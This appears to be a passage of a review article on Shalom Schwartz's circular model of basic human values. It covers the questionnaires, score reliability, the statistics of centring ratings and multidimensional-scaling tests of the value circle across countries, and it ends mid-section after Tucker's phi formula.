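# Conflicts between basic human values as measured in cross-national surveys

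## The circular model of basic values

In psychology, a basic value is a broad goal, such as security or independence, that a person treats as a guiding principle across situations. Since the late 1980s, researchers have surveyed people in dozens of countries about such goals. Most of them now use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's model, which arranges ten values in a circle. A person can easily pursue neighbouring values together, but pursuing one value tends to hinder the pursuit of those on the opposite side of the circle.

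Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defined values as desirable goals that reach beyond any single situation, differ in importance and guide the life of a person or group. This definition includes security and independence but excludes thirst, which is a bodily need, and a preference for blue ties, which concerns one kind of object. Nearly everyone approves of honesty, safety and success, so researchers learn little from approval alone. People differ in their value priorities, meaning the importance they give each value relative to their other values. They seldom consult these priorities consciously. According to Schwartz (2022), people become aware of their values when an action would serve one value they cherish and harm another.

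### From Rokeach's list to a structure

The modern questionnaires developed from a survey that the American social psychologist Milton Rokeach published in 1973. Respondents ranked 18 "terminal" values (end states such as freedom, equality or a world at peace) by importance, and then 18 "instrumental" values (ways of behaving, such as being honest or obedient). Rokeach had no theory of what kinds of values exist, so he tried to cover them broadly. According to Schwartz, he collected values from the literature, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits, then narrowed them to 36 that differed as much as possible in meaning and correlated as little as possible.

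Because this procedure kept items that barely correlated with one another, the resulting list was very unlikely to fall into a few clusters. Rokeach concluded that the 36 values were unlikely to be reduced to a smaller number of factors. He still suspected that some kinds of values conflict with others, such as personal values with social ones, and he based a model of political ideology on just two of his items, freedom and equality.

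In *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values*, Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky (1987) derived eight domains of values from three things every human being has to cope with: biological needs, the need to coordinate with other people, and the demands of group survival. The domains were enjoyment, security, social power, achievement, self-direction, prosocial, restrictive conformity and maturity. They also proposed that the structure of these domains depends on whether giving two values high priority at the same time is feasible or contradictory. To test this, they took ratings of Rokeach's 36 values from 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany, and used a mapping technique that places strongly correlated items close together. The maps showed the predicted domains and arrangement.

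Schwartz and Bilsky (1990), in *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values*, added Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States, and found similar relations among the domains, with an exception in Hong Kong. Schwartz (1992), in *Universals in the content and structure of values*, extended the work to 20 countries and settled on ten values and two dimensions of conflict.

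Schwartz dropped the division into terminal and instrumental values, partly because of a study by Weishut. In that study, 166 Israeli teachers rated 16 values, each phrased both as an end state and as a way of behaving. The phrasing made practically no difference to the ratings.

### The ten values in order

Each of the ten values serves one or more of the three universal requirements. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives conformity from two of them, smooth interaction and group cohesion, because both require people to restrain impulses that might hurt others. He derives self-direction from the individual's need for mastery and the need for autonomy in dealing with others. In his account, people come to universalism only after they meet outsiders and recognize that groups depend on one another and that natural resources are scarce.

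The table follows the circle from self-direction round to universalism, which is again a neighbour of self-direction.

| Basic value | Goal | Sample items | Higher-order value | Focus | Growth or self-protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | freedom, creativity | Openness to change | Personal | Growth |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | daring, a varied life | Openness to change | Personal | Growth |
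| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | pleasure, enjoying life | Openness to change and self-enhancement | Personal | Growth |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | successful, ambitious | Self-enhancement | Personal | Both |
| Power | Status; control over people and resources | authority, wealth | Self-enhancement | Personal | Self-protection |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | national security, social order | Conservation | Social (borderline) | Self-protection |
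| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | obedient, politeness | Conservation | Social | Self-protection |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited custom and religion | devout, humble | Conservation | Social | Self-protection |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | helpful, honest | Self-transcendence | Social | Growth |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and nature | equality, social justice | Self-transcendence | Social (borderline) | Growth |

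Conformity and tradition share one wedge, with tradition on the outer side. Both mean subordinating oneself to what others expect. People who value conformity defer to parents, teachers or bosses, whose expectations may change, while those who value tradition defer to fixed expectations from the past.

The circle is divided into four higher-order values. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz also divides the circle in half in two other ways. The first separates values with a personal focus (openness to change and self-enhancement), which concern how people pursue their own interests, from values with a social focus (conservation and self-transcendence), which concern how people relate to others and affect their interests. Security and universalism lie on the border between the two because each concerns both one's own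 interests and other people's. The second separates growth values (openness to change and self-transcendence) from self-protection values (conservation and self-enhancement). The rationale is that people pursue power, security, conformity and tradition partly to control anxiety, and pursue growth values when they are relatively free of it.

Nobody can prove that the ten values include every basic value, and Schwartz does not claim to. He considered an eleventh, spirituality, but in most samples its items did not form a separate region. Researchers in 18 countries added items they thought were missing from his survey. According to Schwartz, these items correlated with the existing values as expected and revealed no new value.

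The division into ten values is a convenience. Schwartz compares the circle to the colour circle, where each hue shades into the next and the observer decides how many to name. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same circle into 19 values. It splits self-direction into thought and action, power into dominance and resources, security into personal and societal, conformity into rules and interpersonal conformity, benevolence into caring and dependability, and universalism into concern, nature and tolerance. It leaves stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition undivided, and adds two values at the borders between existing ones: face (protecting one's public image) and humility. The finer division can matter for predicting opinions. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued societal security tended to think immigration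 had bad consequences, while valuing personal security did not predict that opinion.

The circular order also allows predictions that a list of values would not. If an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others should decrease step by step in both directions around the circle. Schwartz tested this with data from more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2002–03, who said whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated negatively with conformity and tradition, and positively with hedonism and universalism.

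### Why some values oppose each other

Schwartz's argument starts from actions and their consequences. For example, an employee who defies an order expresses self-direction, and also stimulation if the act is exciting, as it may well be, but violates conformity. The 19-value version of the model describes this conflict more precisely. Conformity to rules probably conflicts most with freedom of action, because always following the rules leaves a person little freedom to decide what to do. Tradition probably conflicts most with freedom of thought, because insisting on traditional beliefs limits it.

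Universalism and power oppose each other for a different reason. People who seek power want to stand above others and control what they do or can have, whereas people who prioritize universalism accept others as equals and care about their welfare. A manager who lets the whole staff vote on how to divide a bonus serves equality but gives up a means of control. Schwartz counts this conflict among those that people experience nearly everywhere. Both oppositions, self-direction against conformity and universalism against power, also cross both lines that halve the circle. For example, self-direction combines personal focus with growth, while conformity combines social focus with self-protection.

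Neighbouring values on the circle share a motive. Achievement and power both involve wanting esteem and superiority. Schwartz thinks power and security share the wish to ward off uncertainty by controlling relationships and resources. Benevolence and conformity both lead people to cooperate, although benevolent people do so because they want to and conforming people do so to avoid trouble. Motives change gradually around the circle, so that values on opposite sides have opposing motives.

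This explains why one act may fail to serve two values, but it does not yet explain why people who rank self-direction high should rank conformity low. Schwartz points out that people pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings. For example, a civil servant can follow every regulation on weekdays and climb mountains alone at the weekend.

Schwartz proposes that people adapt their priorities to their circumstances, giving more importance to values they can readily act on and less to values whose pursuit is blocked. This may explain how conflicts between values in particular actions come to affect how a person ranks them. Research by the sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler found that workers whose jobs allowed them freedom of choice came to value self-direction more and conformity less. The explanation is weaker for universalism and power,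 because Schwartz treats power as an exception. People who are short of money and security come to care more about it.

Schwartz also revised the theory after seeing the data. An earlier version did not place tradition outside conformity, but tradition appeared there on the maps. Revising the theory was reasonable, but it means that the fit between theory and map in the first 20 countries is not a fully independent test.

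### Three meanings of "value conflict"

The phrase "value conflict" covers at least three things, and survey data bear on them very unequally.

An action conflict arises within one person's decision when one action cannot serve two values, or when serving one value hinders the other. For example, a nurse's supervisor tells her to send a patient home according to the standard routine, but she judges the routine wrong for this patient. She can obey or follow her own judgement.

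Two values are opposed across a group when people who rank one high tend to rank the other low. For example, if nurses in a large hospital rate the importance of deciding for themselves and of following rules, the two priorities are opposed in that hospital if those who put independence near the top of their own list tend to put obedience near the bottom. This can be true even if no nurse feels torn when answering, and a few may put both near the top. The circle maps this pattern, which Schwartz attributes to conflicts that arise when people act on these values.

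People or groups disagree when they hold different value priorities. For example, suppose two sisters inherit farmland. One wants to use it to become the biggest landowner in the district, and the other wants to turn it into a nature reserve. Each may feel no conflict about her own view.

Two people with identical priorities can face the same painful choice between values without disagreeing. If everybody in a country ranked self-direction first and conformity last, to exactly the same degree, they would agree about the two values but still could not obey and defy an order in the same act. A survey there could not detect opposed priorities, because a correlation can only be measured among people whose priorities differ. Schwartz reports evidence for the same structure of values in samples from 67 nations. He means that much the same values are neighbours and much the same values are opposites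 in each sample, but he adds that people may differ substantially in which values they put first.

### Order, distance and correlation

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in an article on the current questionnaire for the 19 values, state that the theory concerns only the order of the values around the circle. Diagrams usually give the values equal wedges, but the distances between them may be unequal. As Schwartz and colleagues note, two values drawn opposite each other are therefore not necessarily the pair most strongly in conflict. The spacing may also differ between countries. Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, found that the division between social and personal focus dominates in most countries, while the division between growth and self-protection is pronounced only in the more economically developed ones.

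The theory predicts that values close together on the circle correlate more positively than distant ones (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025, *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*). It does not require opposite values to correlate negatively in people's raw answers, or neighbours to correlate positively. Rudnev, in *Relations between values vary with economic development*, calls the second requirement a common misconception. For example, if self-direction correlated at 0.5 with stimulation, 0.3 with achievement and 0.1 with conformity, the data would fit the circle because the correlations fall with distance, even though none is negative. All three could be positive simply because some respondents give high marks to everything, including values that matter less to them than the rest.

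## From questionnaire answers to relative priorities

How strongly self-direction and conformity seem to conflict in a survey depends on how people are asked to report their values, and on whether researchers use each rating as it stands or compare it with the same person's other ratings. Comparing ratings this way can turn a correlation near zero into a strongly negative one, even though the answers are the same.

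### Rating values and recognizing oneself

The Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), the older of the two main questionnaires, lists 57 abstract values (56 in the first version), each followed by a short explanation, as in "SOCIAL JUSTICE (correcting injustice, care for the weak)". Respondents first pick the most and least important values from the list, then rate every value as a guiding principle in their lives. Ratings run from 0 (no importance) to 7 (supreme importance), with −1 for values opposed to the respondent's own. The scale is deliberately asymmetrical because people consider most values important and need many points at the top to tell them apart, as Schwartz explains in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003).

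Elderly people and people with little schooling found this task hard. They had to think of "equality" or "wealth" as a principle and then convert its importance into a number. Schwartz's team therefore wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), a set of short descriptions of people. One portrait for self-direction begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him" and adds that he likes to do things in an original way. Respondents rate how much this person is like them by choosing one of six answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". In the standard versions, women read about women and men about men. The team simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

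Respondents judge how similar the person in the portrait is to them, rather than how similar they are to that person. This keeps their attention on the one goal in the portrait. If they started from themselves, Schwartz argues, they would think of many traits the portrait leaves out and might overlook a shared value.

The PVQ comes in three main lengths, which Schwartz (2021) compares with the SVS in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*. The table gives his figures for Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to the items for one value agree (1 is perfect agreement).

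| Form | Items | What respondents judge | Average alpha for the ten values (lowest to highest) | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 57 | Abstract values | 0.61 (0.54–0.71) | Schwartz's early international samples |
| PVQ-21 | 21 | Portraits of two sentences | 0.57 (0.41–0.70) | European Social Survey |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | Portraits of one or two sentences | 0.64 (0.47–0.75) | Separate national and student samples |
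| PVQ-RR | 57 | Portraits of one sentence | 0.77 (0.62–0.84) | Studies of the 19 narrower values |

The most widely used data come from the shortest of these forms. The European Social Survey questions representative samples in about 30 countries every two years, and each round has included the 21 items (European Social Survey, 2023). The survey's designers have since revised the scale to 20 shorter items. In its fifth wave, the World Values Survey, which reaches far beyond Europe, used an even shorter version with one portrait per value. Data from that wave cover 60,004 people in 46 countries. The SVS data cover 64,271 people in 67 countries, but most of those samples consist of schoolteachers or undergraduates.

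Before the first European round, the survey's coordinating team objected to the two-sentence portraits. One describes a man who wants an exciting life and likes taking risks, so someone who wants excitement but dislikes risk has no single right answer. In a Dutch pilot study, researchers split three portraits in half and had people rate each half separately. Allowing for measurement error, the halves correlated at 0.85, 0.91 and 0.95, and the team kept the two-sentence form. It did accept Schwartz's rewording of five portraits that had caused other problems in the pilot. Schwartz later switched to single sentences for the 57-item PVQ-RR, which removes the problem and saves time.

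### What low reliability costs

An average alpha of 0.57 is low by the usual standards of psychology. One reason is the use of two items per value, since alpha rises with the number of items. For two items that correlate at *r*, alpha is roughly 2*r*/(1 + *r*). In data from six countries in the first European round, alpha was 0.39 for tradition and 0.75 for hedonism, which implies correlations of about 0.24 between the tradition items and 0.60 between the hedonism items.

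Schwartz deliberately accepted low alphas because he wanted the items to cover the breadth of each value, and items that cover different things correlate less. One of the two tradition portraits describes someone humble and modest, and the other describes someone who follows the customs of a religion or family, but many devout people are not modest. Two near-identical items about religion would have raised alpha, but the score would then have measured religiosity.

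Retests and comparisons between questionnaires also suggest that people answer with care. When students in Israel filled in the PVQ again after two weeks, the correlations between their first and second scores ranged from 0.66 for self-direction to 0.88 for security. For German students retested after six weeks, the correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.82. In another Israeli study, students completed both the SVS and the PVQ. Their two scores for the same value correlated at between 0.44 (conformity) and 0.70 (stimulation), and every value correlated more strongly with itself across the two questionnaires than with any of the other nine.

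Breadth causes a more serious problem when researchers try to separate neighbouring values. Knoppen and Saris (2009) examined power and achievement in the United Kingdom, Austria and the Netherlands in *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz' Human Values Scale?* One power portrait in the European survey is about being rich, and the other is about getting respect and having people do what one says. These two correlated at only about 0.30, while each correlated with the achievement portraits at 0.34 to 0.45. A statistical model that allows for measurement error can fit these correlations only if power and achievement are nearly the same thing. In the British data, for example, the power items correlated with their underlying value at about 0.55 and the achievement items with theirs at about 0.75, so an observed correlation of 0.40 between a power item and an achievement item requires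 a correlation between the values of 0.40/(0.55 × 0.75), or about 0.97.

Earlier researchers had met this problem and merged the two values, but Knoppen and Saris attribute it to the choice of items. The 40-item form contains two portraits about being in charge and leading others, which belong together much more clearly than wealth and respect do. In a second paper, *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values* (2009), Knoppen and Saris found similar problems in the 40-item form too, using two samples of German students, and proposed 15 more specific values. The PVQ-RR divides the values further, into 19 with three portraits each, and its higher alphas suggest that this works. With the 21-item form, conclusions about the four higher-order values are safer than conclusions about power alone. The higher-order values had alphas between 0.68 and 0.76 in the six countries.

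Unreliable scores can also hide an opposition between values. Random error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the six countries, alpha was 0.45 for self-direction and 0.62 for conformity, so a true correlation of −0.50 between them would appear as about −0.26. The actual reduction may be smaller, because alpha tends to understate the reliability of deliberately broad scales. Still, a weak negative correlation between two-item scores is poor evidence that the underlying opposition is weak.

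### Why raw ratings show little opposition

Random error cannot explain why most of the raw correlations are positive. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) calculated the correlations for all 45 pairs of the ten values in six samples.

| Sample | Form | Pairs with a positive correlation | Lowest correlation | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
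| 327 British psychology students | SVS | 100% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 69 students in Britain | PVQ-40 | 89% | −0.16 | 0.24 |
| 2,261 British residents | PVQ-21 | 96% | −0.03 | 0.24 |
| 151 adults in the United States | PVQ-40 | 76% | −0.24 | 0.20 |
| 75 students in Iran | PVQ-40 | 89% | −0.33 | 0.16 |
| 54,673 residents of 29 European countries | PVQ-21 | 98% | −0.04 | 0.27 |

In the large 2012 European sample, only one pair of values had a negative correlation (−0.04). Europeans' values would seem hardly to conflict if conflict meant that people who rate one value highly give its opposite a low rating.

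One likely cause is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with or rate highly whatever is asked. If some respondents tick "like me" for nearly every portrait and others tick "a little like me", even opposite values will correlate positively. It is hard to tell respondents who agree with everything from those who care about every value, because each PVQ portrait describes somebody who holds a value and none describes somebody who is indifferent to it.

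### Centring one person's answers

Researchers usually correct for this by centring, which means subtracting a person's average rating from each of their ratings. This leaves the relative importance of each value to that person. Here are two invented respondents, Anna and Ben, with scores on a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

| Basic value | Anna | Ben | Both, after centring |
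|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 5.5 | 4.5 | +1.0 |
| Stimulation | 4.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Hedonism | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Achievement | 4.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Power | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Security | 5.0 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| Conformity | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Tradition | 4.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Benevolence | 5.5 | 4.5 | +1.0 |
| Universalism | 5.0 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| Average | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

If Anna rates every value one point higher than Ben does, centring erases that difference and gives them identical value priorities. This makes the scores more accurate if Anna just tends to choose higher ratings, but it loses real information if she cares more than Ben about all ten values.

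A negative centred score means that a person rates a value below their own average, not that they reject it. Anna's 4.0 for tradition corresponds to "somewhat like me", but it becomes −0.5 because her average rating is higher. A centred score can also rise because other ratings fall. If Anna lost interest in pleasure and excitement, her relative priority for tradition would rise even if she became no more traditional.

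The European survey's files code "very much like me" as 1, so GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the scale, recommends reversing the answers first. It also recommends subtracting the average of all 21 items rather than the average of the ten value scores. This gives universalism slightly more weight, because it has three items and every other value has two. Anna's average would change only from 4.50 to 4.52, but the unequal numbers of items matter more for the higher-order values.

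### The negative correlations that centring creates

Centring lowers correlations for purely arithmetical reasons. Suppose a questionnaire gives each person *k* scores, with equal variances and the same correlation *r* between every pair. After centring, each person's scores add up to zero. Because this sum never varies, its covariance with any one centred score is also zero.

That covariance has two parts: the score's own variance, *V*, and its covariance, *C*, with each of the *k* − 1 other scores. Therefore:

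*V* + (*k* − 1)*C* = 0

The correlation between any two centred scores is *C*/*V*, which gives:

*C*/*V* = −1/(*k* − 1)

The centred correlation does not depend on the original correlation *r*, except that when *r* = 1 nothing is left after centring. It is −1/9 (about −0.11) for ten values, −1/3 (about −0.33) for four higher-order values of equal size, and about −0.06 for 19 values. If a researcher centred just self-direction and conformity, the two scores would correlate at exactly −1 whatever people had answered.

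These figures are the baselines for interpreting centred correlations. A correlation of −0.30 between two of the ten values is well below the baseline of −0.11, which suggests a real opposition in priorities. Between two of the four higher-order values, −0.30 is about what centring produces when no pair is more opposed than any other.

Real scores do not have equal variances and correlations, but the average covariance between centred scores still always equals minus their average variance divided by *k* − 1. If some neighbouring values correlate positively after centring, other pairs must fall below the baseline. Because centring guarantees some negative correlations, the evidence for the value circle is which pairs are negative.

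With the 21 European items, the four higher-order values are not of equal size. Openness to change (including hedonism) and conservation have six items each, self-transcendence has five and self-enhancement has four. Suppose all 21 items have equal variances and intercorrelations, and a researcher subtracts the average of all 21. Two groups of *a* and *b* items then have a baseline correlation of

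−√[*ab* / ((21 − *a*)(21 − *b*))]

This correlation is −0.40 between openness and conservation and −0.27 between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. The difference comes only from the number of questions, so a study that found exactly these two correlations would not show that Europeans are more divided over the first pair of values than over the second.

A similar calculation shows how much centring can change the correlations in one data set. It assumes that the ten values have equal variances and are all equally related to the person's average. If *A* is the average of all the correlations in the ten-by-ten table of values, including each value's correlation of 1 with itself, centring changes a raw correlation *r* into (*r* − *A*)/(1 − *A*). In the 2012 European sample, the average correlation between different values is 0.27, which makes *A* about 0.34. The highest raw correlation,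 0.57, becomes roughly 0.35, and the lowest, −0.04, becomes roughly −0.58. These figures are rough because the assumption holds only approximately in that sample, but one researcher could see "almost no opposition" in the raw correlations while another saw "strong opposition" in the centred ones.

Both descriptions are correct. People who rate one value highly in absolute terms do not generally rate its opposite low, but people who rate a value above their own average do tend to rate its opposite below that average. The formula also keeps the pairs of values in the same order, from most to least positively correlated, so centring cannot produce a circular order from scores that had none.

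Another technical problem with centred scores is that Anna's tenth score adds no information, because anyone can work it out from the other nine. *Factor analysis of ipsative data*, a simulation study in *Psicothema*, explains that this makes the table of covariances singular, meaning that it has no inverse, so classical factor analysis does not work. (Data are "ipsative" when each person's scores have meaning only relative to that person's other scores.) Partly for such reasons, researchers often use centred data for some analyses and raw data for others in the same article.

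### What the average contains

To find out what researchers lose by centring, or subtracting each person's average rating from their scores, Borg and Bardi began by calculating the first principal component of the ten values in each sample, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between people. It accounted for 27% to 46% of the variance and correlated at 0.978 to 0.995 with people's average rating. Centring therefore removes almost exactly this component, the largest single difference between respondents.

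They then tested whether centring makes the ten values fit a circle better. They used multidimensional scaling (MDS), the kind of mapping Schwartz and Bilsky had used, and required the values to lie on a perfect circle. The misfit between the circle and the data was smaller with centred ratings in all six samples. In the European sample it fell by more than half, from 0.101 to 0.045.

Borg and Bardi had also expected centred data to fit better in general, and they count their MDS predictions as confirmed. But in their own results, raw ratings fitted slightly better in every sample when the values could be placed anywhere on the map. Among the British psychology students, for example, the misfit was 0.078 for raw ratings and 0.128 for centred ones. Centring makes the map rounder, but not necessarily more accurate. The values appeared in roughly Schwartz's order with both kinds of data.

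Unfolding gave a clearer view of each person's average rating. This method places people and values in one space, with people closest to the values they rate highest. The raw ratings required three dimensions. The ten values lay almost flat, in a circle, and people were scattered above and below it. People with higher average ratings were closer to the plane of the circle, and the correlation between average rating and distance from the plane ranged from −0.76 to −0.87 in the five samples analysed this way. Value priorities and overall rating level are therefore largely separate, and a researcher can keep both.

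Whether to keep the overall level of a person's ratings depends on what it measures. Borg and Bardi suggest that it measures "value-guidedness", or how much a person cares about principles of any kind. If so, people with higher average ratings should feel that their lives have direction. In the European sample, the average rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life, 0.21 with optimism and 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself. It correlated more weakly with how often people met friends (0.09) and attended religious services (0.07), as they had expected.

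Acquiescence could produce much of the same pattern. Respondents reported their optimism and positive feelings about themselves by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, and someone who agrees with everything will agree with these too. Acquiescence is a less obvious explanation for the correlations with having had a lot of energy in the past week (0.17) and with health (0.14), because those questions did not call for agreement. Still, these are small correlations between self-reports from one interview. They show that the average is not pure noise, but not that it measures devotion to values.

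The choice between raw and centred ratings affects other findings. Borg and Bardi found that power correlated with a sense of direction at 0.07 when they used raw ratings and at −0.06 when they centred them. The correlation between security and optimism fell from 0.02 to −0.13. With raw ratings, people who value security seem about as optimistic as others, but with centred ratings, people who put security ahead of their other values seem slightly less optimistic. Tradition, however, predicted religiosity about equally well in both forms (0.33 and 0.30), because the link between them is specific and strong.

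### The case for centring and its limits

Schwartz's main argument for correcting the ratings rests on his view that actions depend on trade-offs between values. Going to church, for example, can serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. A person who rates all seven at 6 has no more reason to go than a person who rates all seven at 3. The decision should depend on whether the person rates the first four values above the other three. If he is right, researchers need to know how important each value is relative to a person's other values, and the person's average rating obscures this.

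Schwartz prefers a slightly different correction from centring, in which researchers keep the raw ratings but control for each person's average rating when they relate values to other variables. The two corrections gave nearly the same results in Borg and Bardi's data. Schwartz advises against also equalizing the spread of each person's ratings, because some people distinguish more sharply than others between what matters to them and what does not, and he regards this as a real difference between people.

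The trade-off argument is convincing when an action pits values against each other, but weaker when the question is how much effort someone will put into acting on a value. Two people may both rank universalism first, but if one of them cares little about any value, the other seems more likely to give up every Saturday to a refugee charity. Centring their scores would make the two look alike.

There is some evidence that removing each person's average answer helps. Borg and Bardi cite research by Rammstedt, Goldberg and Borg on personality questionnaires. Among people with little formal education, the expected five personality traits emerged clearly only after the researchers removed this average. Borg and Bardi also cite He and van de Vijver, who followed people over time and advised against such corrections because ways of answering overlapped with personality and values.

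In *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values* (2021), Maksim Rudnev compared scores with and without centring on simulated data, where the researcher sets the "true" values and can check which method recovers them. Centring gave more accurate scores when the data contained a common factor, meaning something that raised or lowered all of a person's ratings together. The exception was when the values themselves were consistently and positively correlated, because centring then removed a real similarity between the values as if it were a habit of answering.

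In the 2020 preprint of *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, centring tended to increase bias when the true values were positively correlated with each other or with the common factor. Raw scores were biased when the common factor varied a lot compared with the values, and when the true values were negatively correlated. Schwartz's theory describes opposed values, which favours centring, but it does not establish how much the common factor varies or whether it is related to particular values. Rudnev considers several explanations for this factor, including a response style, a wish to look good and an overall level of motivation, and finds that none has been proved to be the only one. He concludes that no general advice for or against centring is possible.

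Europe's average correlation of 0.27 between values could mean that people who care more about one value generally care more about the others. It could also arise if the ten values had a true average correlation of −0.11 and people differed in how readily they give high ratings. A tendency with about half the variance of the values themselves would be enough to raise the average correlation from −0.11 to 0.27. Raw ratings alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, so researchers also need other kinds of evidence, such as portraits of people who do not care about a value, or records of what respondents do.

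## Testing the circle across countries

The circle concerns only which pairs of values correlate more strongly than others, regardless of why most raw correlations are positive. Researchers have tested it in two ways. Most have turned the correlations into a map and checked whether the values appear around it in Schwartz's order. A few have fitted an equation in which the correlation between two values depends on the angle between them. The maps, based on samples from every inhabited continent, have mostly supported the theory, while the equation fits some populations well and others badly.

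### How correlations become a map

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) places strongly correlated values close together on a map and weakly correlated ones far apart. Value researchers usually choose a version that uses only the ranking of the correlations: the higher a pair's correlation ranks, the shorter the distance between the two values should be. A program starts from a rough arrangement and moves the points until the distances follow this ranking as closely as possible.

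Here are invented correlations between six values, listed in their order around the circle.

| | Self-direction | Hedonism | Power | Conformity | Benevolence | Universalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Hedonism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Power | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Conformity | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Benevolence | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
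| Universalism | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Each value correlates at 0.6 with its two neighbours, at 0.4 with the values two steps away and at 0.3 with the value three steps away. A regular hexagon reproduces this ranking. If its corners lie 1 cm from the centre, neighbours are 1 cm apart, values two steps apart are 1.73 cm apart, and values three steps apart are 2 cm apart.

Self-direction and conformity are therefore on opposite sides of the map, even though people who rate one highly also tend, weakly, to rate the other highly. The distances on such a map show which values are least correlated, but not whether that lowest correlation is 0.3 or −0.6. Centring these six scores would change the correlations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 to about 0.11, −0.33 and −0.56, but their ranking, and therefore the map, would stay the same.

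Some sets of correlations don't fit on a flat map. If all six values correlated with one another at 0.4, the six points would have to be equally far apart, but a flat map can have at most three such points. The program would still draw a map, but its distances would be wrong. Researchers measure this misfit as "stress", which is zero for the hexagon. *From Affect to Values*, a recent study that scores people's values from text as well as from questionnaires, gives the usual benchmarks of 0.20 for poor, 0.10 for fair and 0.05 for good.

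### The early maps

Schwartz's first maps plotted the 56 items of his survey individually rather than as ten scores. On each map, he looked for regions separated by lines running out from the centre, like slices of a cake. He accepted a region as benevolence, for example, if at least 70% of its items were ones he had judged in advance to express benevolence. In *Universals in the content and structure of values*, he applied this method to 20 countries. On a map that averaged 36 samples from those countries, each of the ten values had its own region.

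By 1994 Schwartz had 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents, most of them schoolteachers or students. He drew a separate map for each sample. The opposition between openness to change and conservation appeared in 96 of the 97, and the opposition between self-enhancement and self-transcendence in 94.

The exact order of the ten values was much less regular. Schwartz counted how many swaps of neighbouring regions would restore the predicted order. If only hedonism was out of place, lying between self-direction and stimulation, one swap would be enough. He counted half a swap if tradition lay beside conformity instead of outside it. Ten samples needed no swaps, and the median was 1.7. All but one sample came significantly closer to the predicted order than a random order would, but results could differ a lot within one country. Two samples of about 200 Chinese teachers needed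 1.5 and 6 swaps. Schwartz concluded that the precise order is not universal, but that it is a reasonable approximation in the vast majority of samples.

The average of 36 samples matched the theory perfectly, while only ten of 97 separate samples did. This can happen when samples deviate in different directions. Schwartz points out that averaging removes both random noise and whatever is peculiar to one culture, so a perfect average map is compatible with imperfect maps in most countries.

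Much of the deviation is probably noise. In a sample of 250 people, true correlations of 0.4 and 0.3 would come out in the wrong order roughly one time in ten, and a map of ten values depends on 45 correlations. In *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values*, Schwartz and Sagiv (1995) examined 88 samples from 40 countries and found that about 16% of items fell outside the region of their usual value in the average sample. Schwartz attributes about two-thirds of the moves into a neighbouring region to statistical error.

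*Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) raises two objections to these maps. Drawing boundaries by eye leaves room for judgement, and work by Hubert, Arabie and Meulman showed that MDS is biased towards circular arrangements. This bias weakens the evidence for the circular shape more than the evidence for the order of the values. Ten values can go round a circle in 181,440 orders, not counting rotations and mirror images, and the bias does not favour any one of them. A sample that comes within two swaps of the predicted order has therefore passed a demanding test, even if the roundness of its map is weak evidence that the values form a circle.

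### The order of 19 values in 49 groups

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) used a numerical comparison instead of judging by eye. Between 2017 and 2020, they collected answers to the PVQ-RR, the questionnaire with three portraits for each of 19 values, from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The groups ranged in size from 226 Romanians to 6,867 Americans, and most were convenience samples.

Schwartz and Cieciuch centred the scores, averaged the correlations across the groups, weighting each group equally, and mapped the result. All 19 values appeared in the predicted order. The spacing was uneven, as the theory allows. Face filled a large gap between self-enhancement and conservation, and humility filled another between conservation and self-transcendence. Societal security lay slightly nearer the centre than expected because it correlated more positively with the universalism values than its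 position implied. They suggest that societal security and universalism both express an interest in the well-being of the wider society.

They then compared each group's map with this pooled map. Turning a map round or flipping it over does not change the distances on it, so they first rotated every group's map to match the pooled one as closely as possible. Next they compared the positions of the values along each of the two dimensions, using Tucker's phi:

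φ = Σ*xy* / √(Σ*x*² Σ*y*²)

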